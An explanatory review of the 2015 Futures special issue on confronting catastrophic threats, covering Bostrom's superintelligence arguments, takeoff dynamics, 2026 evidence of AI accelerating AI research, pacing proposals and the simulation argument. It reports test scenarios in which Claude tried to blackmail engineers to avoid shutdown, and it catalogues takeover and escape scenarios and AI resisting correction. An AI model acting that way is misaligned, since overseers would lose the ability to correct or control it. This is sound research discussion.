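# The 2015 Futures special issue "Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity"

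## What the special issue set out to do, what it contains, and its place among similar collections

In September 2015 the academic journal *Futures* published the special issue "Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity" (volume 72, pages 1 to 96). It covers what people can do about threats that could end civilization or the human species, including nuclear war, global crop failure and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The editors were Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee. Two of the ten articles are about AI, and the papers on survival shelters and on what motivates people to act also discuss it.

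A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe harm to human civilization worldwide. This definition doesn't specify how severe, and *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) calls the field's most cited definition "perhaps vaguest" as well. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The difference is whether humanity can recover. A war that killed half of all people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single decision-making body with effective control at the global level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. The issue's editorial defines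 "singleton" simply as global government, which leaves out a dominant AI.

### The case for a practical turn

Baum and Tonn (2015) gave two reasons for the theme in their three-page editorial, *Introduction*. One was that most work on catastrophic threats had dealt either with philosophical matters, such as how much a catastrophe would matter morally and why its probability is so hard to estimate, or with the nature and size of the threats. How to confront them had received less study "as an integrated field of research". The editors granted that many people had already worked on how to confront particular threats, such as global warming and nuclear war, but they saw a lack of work on the responses taken together.

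Their other reason was that confronting the threats is arguably the most important part of the subject, because the threats are real and people need to know what to do about them.

The editors did not back up this observation with a count of papers, but Jehn and colleagues later made one. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", found 3,437, and grouped them by how much their reference lists overlap. Two groups were most prominent between 2000 and 2010. One consists of foundational texts on concepts and ethics, which fits the editors' description well. The other is about governance, which fits less well because governing a risk is one way of confronting it, though this group also contains work on definitions. So the editors were roughly right about a field that was still tiny, with about ten documents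 in 2010 compared with more than 150 in 2023.

The second reason is harder to accept as it stands, because anyone choosing between two protective measures needs some idea of how likely each threat is and how much each measure would help. The choice therefore still depends on the probabilities that the editors hoped to move beyond. Baum and Tonn partly concede this at the end of the editorial, where they write that scholars are "just scratching the surface" and that only crude generalizations are possible about which actions work best.

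### An open call, and what came in

Baum (2014) announced the call for papers in GCRI's spring newsletter, with a deadline of 1 September 2014. The call was for papers on "opportunities for action now", whether to prevent catastrophes, make them less likely, or help humanity endure them. It was open to people from any discipline, including those with no formal background in futures studies. The editors judged submissions on intellectual merit and fit with the theme, without trying to balance topics or authors.

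The table of contents therefore reflects which submissions the editors found good enough, not how they ranked the threats. Two of the ten papers are about AI, but this doesn't show that the editors thought AI made up a fifth of the problem. The share is close to the field's norm, since Jehn and colleagues find that around a quarter of publications each year focus on AI. An open call also reaches some people more easily than others. Baum wrote or co-wrote three of the ten articles, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra each contributed to two, and half of the articles have at least one of the three as an author.

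GCRI's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, a web page about the issue, gives the number of original articles as eleven. That figure includes the editorial, and one of the other ten is a book review. In order, the ten are:

1. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley survey people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about threats to humanity's future.
2. Andy Majot and Roman Yampolskiy consider what could happen if quantum computers broke current methods of encryption.
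3. Milan Ćirković links the risk from AI to the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.
4. Miles Brundage reviews *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.
5. Nick Beckstead doubts that refuges, places designed to keep a small group alive through a global catastrophe, are a cost-effective way to help humanity recover.
6. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra examine designs for refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface.
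7. Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce ask how to feed everyone after a catastrophe that kills crops or blocks the sun. They calculate that existing vegetation and fossil fuels could keep all of humanity alive for at least five years, for instance through mushrooms grown on trees and edible bacteria fed on natural gas, if production could grow fast enough.
8. Baum surveys responses to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause. Some make war less likely, some would make the winter milder by cutting the number of weapons, and some would help people live through it.
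9. Haqq-Misra asks whether humanity should enlarge the polar ice caps to get a colder and steadier climate, a project that would take millennia.
10. Baum asks how to win support for preventing catastrophes from people whom the far future does not move.

On AI, the issue contains a philosophical argument and a book review. No article has an AI forecast or a detailed AI scenario as its main subject, and none goes through the possible responses to AI and says who could carry them out, as Baum does for nuclear winter. The issue's turn toward practical responses went furthest on food and shelter.

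### The collections before and after

GCRI names two predecessors and says the issue is more practical than both. The earlier is *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. It accompanied a conference in Oxford the same year, and Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest editorial*, describe the conference and book as a landmark. The book included a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, so AI was clearly part of the field seven years before Baum and Tonn's issue appeared.

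The other predecessor was a 2009 special issue of *Futures* itself, "Human extinction", which Tonn and Donald MacGregor edited and which relied largely on stories. *Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes and colleagues, 2009) offered ways to structure them. In their introduction, *Are we doomed?*, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) argued that it would be difficult to kill off the last human beings but that several risks might combine to do it, and the scenarios follow that pattern. In the editors' own scenario, *A Singular Chain of Events*, disasters first cut the human population severely within a few years. Civilization and its technology then regress, and more people die. Finally, global environmental changes arrive for which the survivors are unprepared, and the last human being dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. The scenario in *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009)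 runs only from 2010 to about 2080. It begins with global warming, famine and resource wars, followed by the release of deadly engineered organisms and then an impact from space. Neither paper's abstract lists AI among the causes.

The 2015 issue looks like a response to these scenarios. If extinction requires a long chain of events, food and shelter after the first disaster could break the chain, and four of the ten articles deal with one or the other. Baum and Tonn do not describe the issue as a response, but Tonn edited both issues and the articles fit the scenarios closely.

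*Futures* returned to the subject in 2018 with an issue that grew out of a Cambridge conference two years earlier. In the editorial, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to widen the field and connect it with other kinds of expertise. They thought that research had concentrated on sudden "knock out" events, such as asteroid impacts and artificial superintelligence, and they gave space to slower declines that one group of contributors named "boring apocalypses". The contents list from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge runs from ecosystem collapse to chemical weapons and criminal law, and none of the papers on it is devoted to AI risk. AI comes up mostly in a paper on the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Published four years before ChatGPT, the paper calls speculation about general AI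 "somewhat premature" and warns that it draws attention away from the specialized AI already in use. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept the point about narrow attention but reply that studying one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another, which seems a little hasty given how few researchers the field has.

A reader who followed the subject only through *Futures* would therefore have found less about AI in 2018 than in 2015. By contrast, three of the ten papers in the 2019 special issue of another journal, *Foresight*, form a group on AI risk. That issue came out of a two-month research programme in Gothenburg. As Häggström and Rhodes summarize the three papers, Yampolskiy draws lessons from past failures of AI systems, Häggström examines how one might predict the goals of a superintelligent machine, and Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a very rapid machine takeover is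 less plausible than many suppose. Jebari and Lundborg's paper is the only one in the group that questions the premise of the other discussions. The issue's two papers on concrete action cover topics from the 2015 issue, islands as refuges and food without sunlight. CSER's list of authors includes Baum, Denkenberger, Pearce and Yampolskiy, who also wrote for the 2015 issue.

### Later catalogues of AI scenarios

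The 2015 issue lacks detailed AI scenarios, but within a few years Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* had collected several dozen ways in which AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilization. The paper's baseline scenario, taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that AI grows steadily more powerful until one system can improve itself, overtakes all the others and becomes a singleton. Denkenberger also co-wrote the food and refuge papers, and in the acknowledgements he and Turchin thank Yampolskiy and Baum for ideas.

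The AI catastrophe scenarios fall on a grid with two axes. The first is the power of the AI, in three broad stages. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. Young AI is slightly above human level, already improving itself, and still has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the world. The second axis is whose agency causes the catastrophe: people who make mistakes, people who want destruction, people who gamble for profit, the AI itself, several parties locked in a race, or nobody. Examples from different cells include a narrow AI that helps terrorists with biotechnology, a confined young AI that sets off a disaster to escape, and a cold war between two mature AIs. Since power grows with time, the first axis indicates how long there is to prepare, and the second indicates whom the precautions should be aimed at.

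Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from the length of their list that AI safety has no single simple solution, but the length alone does not establish this. Several of the scenarios share a cause, an AI whose goals differ from those of its makers, and a method that reliably dealt with that cause would prevent them all. They also leave the relative probability of the scenarios to future work, so the grid does not show which ones deserve attention first. It is more useful for checking that no scenario has been overlooked. Their section on narrow AI, for example, describes programs that read a person's email and write convincing fraudulent messages in the same style, a threat that does not require superintelligence.

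Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, catalogues methods for exploring the future of AI, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger catalogue outcomes. Avin argues that no tool can reliably predict that future, but some are better than others at widening the range of futures people consider. Novels and films reach the most people, but they have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. Books by experts in one discipline are more carefully argued, but their predictions have a poor record. Surveys of experts show what the experts believe but not why. Avin is most hopeful about workshops and role-play in which people with different knowledge act out a scenario together, and this conclusion led to an exercise called *Intelligence Rising*. By that standard, the 2015 issue's treatment of AI was narrow, since both of its papers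 on the subject are the work of a single author.

A more hostile assessment came from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the assumptions behind futures in which AI escapes human control. They searched two large indexes of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. Many of these papers define AI through a contest with humans. A considerable share attribute consciousness or autonomy to future systems without showing how these would arise. Calculations of dates and probabilities are widespread, and Bareis and colleagues think the numbers make guesses look precise. They list Turchin and Denkenberger's classification among the papers that refer to an expert survey for dates. Almost none of the 81 papers discuss what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

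That last criticism is fair, and it applies to Turchin and Denkenberger's grid, which orders scenarios by the power of the AI and not by what that power would require. But omitting a precondition leaves a gap in an argument without making its conclusion false, and chips and money might turn out to be plentiful. Bareis and colleagues claim more than a survey of omissions can support when they label these futures "wishful worries". Their search closed in September 2024, so it misses everything written about the far more capable systems built since. It also left out books, including Bostrom's, where much of the case for AI risk was first made at length.

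### Evidence of the issue's influence

Of the special issue's articles, Denkenberger and Pearce's paper on food has left the clearest trace in later literature. Jehn and colleagues identify ten groups of literature, including one on global resilience and food security that begins in 2015. They name two foundational documents for this group, the Denkenberger and Pearce article and a paper published the same year in a different journal, whose authors include Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce. They write that most of the group's literature from the next ten years connects back to these two papers.

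There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Jehn works at Denkenberger's organization, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and both Denkenberger and Baum commented on drafts of the review. According to the review, a small set of authors writes most of the papers in this group, so part of this line of research is people building on their own earlier work. Still, the research barely existed before 2015 and has since produced studies of particular foods, their nutrition and their cost, which is a real result for an issue that called for practical steps.

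There is less evidence for the other articles. Jehn and colleagues cite Baum's paper on motives in a sentence about the value of future generations. They place Ćirković's paper in their AI group under "arguments for optimism", alongside other works arguing for attention to different risks instead. They typically mention any relevant document that falls into one of their groups, so a mention shows little more than that a paper is part of the literature. Their reference list does not include Brundage's review or either refuge paper. Bareis and colleagues cite nothing from the issue, but their reference list does not include all of the 81 papers; they published the complete list separately.

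Baum wrote in 2014 that *Futures* had probably published more on global catastrophic risk than any other journal, and in 2025 Jehn and colleagues still found it the closest thing the field has to a journal of its own. Almost all of that work falls into the group they call foundational, and research on AI risk mostly appears elsewhere.

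## Brundage's review of Superintelligence: the argument and the objections to it

The special issue discusses AI most directly in a four-page book review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). Brundage came to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from responsible innovation, a field that studies how to bring social values into the design and governance of technology. He thought the book had demolished what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today.

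Brundage argues that highly intelligent systems may be decades away, but that keeping them safe looks hard enough to justify serious research now. He doesn't say that superintelligence is near or that an AI takeover is likely. He thought opinion writers missed this argument when they answered the worries of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by listing what AI could not yet do. The AI developer Ben Goertzel, a much harsher reviewer, also saw the force of the argument. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) restates Bostrom's position as the claim that even a 1 percent chance that human-level AI is close would be a major risk.

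### From digital minds to danger by default

Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, such as sped-up emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, and finds AI the most plausible. A digital mind has advantages over a brain, because its owners can copy it, edit it, and add memory or processors. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's idea that a village idiot is probably closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, so there is no natural reason for progress to stop at the human level.

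Bostrom next considers the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks a moderate or fast takeoff is more likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. In a slow takeoff, rivals can catch up and governments can react, but in a fast one, a lead of a few months might let a single project become a singleton, so far ahead that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were.

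How bad that would be depends on the superintelligence's goals, and Bostrom has two theses about them. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so a mind as able as Einstein's could without contradiction want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. One is staying in existence, since the grass counter can count more grass if nobody switches it off. The others are keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

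The two theses are alarming only in combination. Orthogonality allows for machines with odd but harmless goals, and an AI that shared our goals could pursue resources on our behalf. But if both theses hold, a mistake in an AI's final goals gives it reasons to resist correction and to take what people need. Brundage compares such a system to a genie that does what we asked and not what we wished we had asked. He quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who said that an AI told to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom also considers safeguards that seem obvious, such as an "oracle" AI that only answers questions, and finds most of them surprisingly dangerous.

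Brundage finds this part of the argument persuasive. Goertzel doesn't, and he has a point about the logic. Orthogonality concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often engineers would produce the bad ones. Goertzel complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often argue that disaster is possible and then treat it as likely. He adds that they treat the dangers of reward-maximizing systems as dangers of AI in general. To show that disaster is the default outcome and not just a possible one, Bostrom also needs the claim that good goals are hard to specify, and Armstrong's joke illustrates that difficulty without showing how great it is.

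There is now some evidence on instrumental convergence. Fortune (2026) describes tests in which Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down, as the thesis predicts. But this happened in scenarios designed to test the model, and a language model may also be imitating the many stories about machines that try to survive.

### Bostrom's formula

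Brundage is less convinced by the takeoff argument, which he says "hardly settles the issue". At its centre is a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The higher it is, the less improvement the same effort produces.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the growth rate depends on recalcitrance. If human researchers supply an effort of 10 and recalcitrance is also 10, intelligence, *I*, rises by one unit a year. If the system then takes over the research and supplies an effort of 10 times its own level, while recalcitrance stays at 10, the rate is 10*I* ÷ 10 = *I*, so *I* grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.69 years. A system that starts at 1 reaches about 148 after five years, against 6 at the human pace.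 But if each improvement makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance also rises to 10 times *I*, the rate is 10*I* ÷ 10*I* = 1, and the system improves by one unit a year, just as it did with human researchers.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. If effort rose with the square of *I* and recalcitrance stayed at 10, the same system would reach infinity after exactly one year, so in practice the model would break down before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this feedback, argues that such runaway growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. A neglected class of curves lies between runaway and exponential growth. These curves outpace any exponential but remain finite at all times.

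Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. His case for a moderate or fast takeoff is that effort will rise at human level, because success attracts money, and will rise faster after crossover, while recalcitrance will probably stay level or fall. It might fall because a project can buy more hardware, or because an AI can quickly read everything people have written. A commenter on a 2014 reading-group post about the chapter objected that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, leaving little more to gain from reading, which is roughly what happened with language models.

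Brundage took one of his three objections from a post by the researcher Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Grace reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and says she does not think it holds. She marks his formula, in which progress equals effort divided by recalcitrance, as true by definition. No experiment can therefore refute it, because if effort doubles and progress doesn't, recalcitrance must have doubled too. Evidence can only show how effort and recalcitrance change. Grace considers one step the most controversial, the claim that if effort is high relative to recalcitrance, either growth will become explosive before crossover or crossover will already be close.

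She uses Google to show how far off crossover can be, even for a company that uses its own product every day. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working time searching. They would save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is a long way from a feedback loop.

### Does more effort bring faster progress?

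Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little empirical evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its rate of progress. This makes her finding sound broader than it was. She looked at one case, renewable energy, and said that she had not looked further. Public funding jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, but the trends in measured progress stayed strikingly straight. That is a good reason to doubt the assumption that funding strongly affects progress, but it is not enough to reject it.

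Much better evidence, from AI development itself, arrived in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes around 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. In Bostrom's terms, the ratio of effort to recalcitrance has roughly doubled.

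The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also had the right to redact, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

The cause is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing power for them. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Once he counts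 the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This dispute hardly affects Grace's objection. Whether the extra effort came from AI or from more computers, progress sped up as effort increased, which the renewable-energy curves had failed to show.

AI research reaches crossover when AI drives most of the progress, not just most of the speed-up. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the difference, then AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40 percent of current progress. On Tadepalli's analysis, the share is below 25 percent. By this arithmetic, Anthropic is short of crossover, though far closer to it than the search engine in Grace's example. The arithmetic is rough because AI was probably already helping somewhat at the old pace.

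Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends almost entirely on the acceleration compounding. A single doubling of pace is as consistent with a one-off step as with the start of an exponential.

### Can one project outrun the world?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he denies that one project could get there far ahead of everyone else. He sees intelligence as a large collection of useful mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it", and innovation is spread over many firms and countries. Hanson doesn't dispute Bostrom's formula. He argues that every project faces much the same ratio of effort to difficulty, and that the rest of the world can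 always put in more effort than any one project. He still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he argued that innovation mostly consists of many little things. He also estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks much less plausible, but his argument about small steps doesn't depend on it.

So far the world looks more like Hanson's than Bostrom's. Several companies compete at the frontier, and a firm that doubles its own pace is still very far from outpacing everyone else combined. But two details of the METR study are a problem for Hanson's argument, which depends on improvements spreading through sale or imitation. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so companies evidently hold secrets that would help their competitors. METR also examined unreleased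 models, and a company that uses such a model in its own research gets a boost that its customers and competitors do not.

How far power would spread also depends on what the feedback loop needs. If better algorithms are enough, one company could run the loop alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if the loop also needs better chip technology, power would be spread among countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and that if it needs a larger industrial base, power would spread wider still. Hanson's conclusion is therefore strongest if hardware limits progress, and Tadepalli's figures suggest that computing power is at least a serious constraint.

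### Bengio's wall, and Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told Popular Science in 2015 that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity (*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*). The same wall might already limit brains, which would explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent even though their brains are bigger than ours. Computers might then become as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge, but no smarter. In the formula, recalcitrance would rise at least as fast as effort, as in the linear case above. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that people could only make informed guesses.

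There is no sign yet of the wall Bengio suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's tests of public models support this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But Bengio never specified the level at which progress would hit the wall, so progress below that level cannot rule it out. His guess that it might be near human level is only now becoming testable.

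Yoshua Bengio's view of the danger has changed a great deal. In January 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) presented him as a sceptic and told worried readers that they misunderstood the state of computer science. By May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he was "pretty much aligned" with the concerns of his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Fortune (2023) reported. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he warned that machines with "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. This is the idea of instrumental convergence. In early 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

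Shortly before that interview, in January 2026, Fortune reported that he was growing more hopeful because of a design in which the core model has no agenda and only makes honest predictions about the world. This design is close to the oracle that Bostrom examined, so Bostrom's doubts about oracles apply to it. None of this retracts the claim that there is a wall. A system can be dangerous without being vastly smarter than people, particularly if its owners can run thousands of copies, so one can believe in both the wall and the danger.

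### What to slow down, and who decides

Brundage's own criticisms concern the book's last chapters, on what society should do. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage finds this "hard to disagree with" but not much help, because Bostrom says little about which technologies to slow or how. Even on brain emulation research, which he discusses at some length, Bostrom reaches no strong conclusion. He also wants AI projects to collaborate, for instance by investing in one another, but doesn't explain how to get competing firms to do so.

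Bostrom also proposes a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage agrees with it but doubts that it is much progress, since people have long called for building shared values into technology. AI already affected billions of people every day in 2015, and he thought that designing and governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence was ever developed. These complaints are fair and match what Baum and Tonn said about the field as a whole, though Brundage doesn't name a technology to slow either.

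In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gave the most detailed plan. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

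The speed limit is a specific answer to Brundage's question of what to slow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests why a wait could work, since it identifies the time needed for one round of the feedback loop as a pivotal and neglected quantity. If one round took 180 days, for example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half, and a wait of 14 days by about 8 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model keeps working in the meantime. Tadepalli's analysis points instead to limiting the computing power that companies devote to research.

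The plan is most open to attack on cooperation. Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract staff and so push others to copy them, and partly on a law that would bind all competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Karpf had already objected from the other side in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He wants regulation, but not from the head of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

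Neither objection shows that a waiting period is a bad idea, because a proposal can be sound even if its author profits from it. The objections bear on who sets the period's length and who checks compliance, and the record favours giving both jobs to outsiders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The November plan does little to meet Brundage's wish for more democratic control of the AI already in everyday use, because all five of its elements concern frontier AI.

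## Two papers on computing: simulated worlds and AI risk, and quantum computers

Ćirković takes the danger from advanced AI as seriously as Brundage does in his review, but recommends more work on other dangers. His reasoning relies on Bostrom's earlier argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, assumes that a computer that copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses, would be conscious. He estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second. Such a computer could therefore run an ancestor-simulation, a simulation of a civilization's own past with conscious people in it, using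 a millionth of its capacity for one second.

The simulation wouldn't have to include every atom, only enough detail to stop the people inside from noticing anything odd. Bostrom still gives this answer to critics such as the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says such critics have estimated what a complete simulation would require, but the argument doesn't need a complete one.

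The argument turns on a number, *x*, which is the product of three others: the fraction of civilizations like ours that reach technological maturity, the fraction of those that run ancestor-simulations, and the average number of simulations that each of those runs. There are then *x* simulated histories for every real one, and if simulated and real histories contain equally many people on average,

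simulated fraction of people like us = *x* ÷ (*x* + 1)

Because a mature civilization could run an enormous number of simulations, *x* is large unless one of the two fractions is almost zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature civilizations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

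Bostrom adds that if you know what fraction of people like you are simulated, and nothing in your experience shows which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that fraction. In 2003 he thought it sensible to spread one's confidence roughly evenly over the three possibilities, and he didn't conclude that we live in a simulation. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a figure of about 20 percent from Bostrom's later work, and in 2025 Bostrom would say only that the probability is "substantial".

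### Ćirković's steps

Bostrom formulated his argument without reference to the AI that would make simulations possible, or to the risks of that AI. Ćirković (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, argues that including them makes it less likely that we live in a simulation, at least "under a range of plausible scenarios". In the editorial on GCRI's website, Baum and Tonn summarize the reasoning roughly as follows:

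1. Simulating humanity takes AI more advanced than the AI that could cause a catastrophe for its makers.
2. Avoiding that catastrophe may require a singleton, which can steer all AI development away from dangerous directions.
3. A singleton could also steer AI away from simulating humanity.
4. We are therefore less likely to be living in a simulation, and should "assign more resources" to dangers such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

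In the formula, a civilization destroyed by its own AI lowers the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, and one that survives under a singleton that abstains from running simulations lowers the fraction that run them. The argument is attractive because *x* falls in both cases.

The first step is plausible. Bostrom expects the simulators to rely on superintelligent AI, which would invent details as people looked at them and fix inconsistencies. But the order of events is less certain than the step implies. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, warns against assuming that superintelligence will make large research simulations obsolete before they become available. However, Saad counts a simulation as large if it models tens of thousands of minds, far fewer than the whole of humanity.

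The second step can be reversed. *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (2015), published online a month after the special issue, argues that a civilization may need large, psychologically realistic simulations to avoid destroying itself. If so, the civilizations that survive would be the ones most practised at simulating people. Both claims are guesses about societies nobody has observed, and I see no strong reason to prefer Ćirković's.

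The third step depends on the word "could", because a singleton could forbid simulations but could also run them with a whole civilization's computers. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that moral disapproval of simulations would not be enough to prevent them, because a civilization would also need a way to enforce a ban. A singleton would be able to enforce one, but it would not necessarily disapprove of simulations.

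### How nearly everyone would have to abstain

The numbers below are invented, and neither Bostrom nor Ćirković uses them, but they show how much abstention the argument needs.

| Fraction reaching maturity | Fraction of those that simulate | Simulations each | *x* | Simulated fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% |
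| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 1 billion | 0.01 | about 1% |

If each simulating civilization runs a thousand simulations, making such civilizations a hundred times rarer cuts the simulated fraction from a half to about 1 percent. At the same rarity, almost everyone is simulated if each runs a billion, and the fraction falls to 1 percent only if one mature civilization in ten billion runs simulations. A billion is a reasonable figure, because Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run that many ancestor-simulations in about 17 minutes, even on his higher estimate of the computation each one needs.

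Harris's argument has the same weakness. It builds on *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, in which the philosopher Preston Greene argues that creating ancestor-simulations is dangerous for the creators. If they are simulated themselves, whoever runs their world might shut it down to stop nested simulations from using up the computing power. Harris concludes that civilizations abstain out of self-interest. On *The Simulation Argument*, a web page that collects the debate, Bostrom answers that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilizations cared more about simulations than about this risk, or if some of their members occasionally ran one against the common interest.

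Ćirković's singleton addresses only half of that answer, since it could stop the disobedient members but has no power over other civilizations. For the simulated fraction to be small, nearly every singleton in the universe would have to make the same choice independently.

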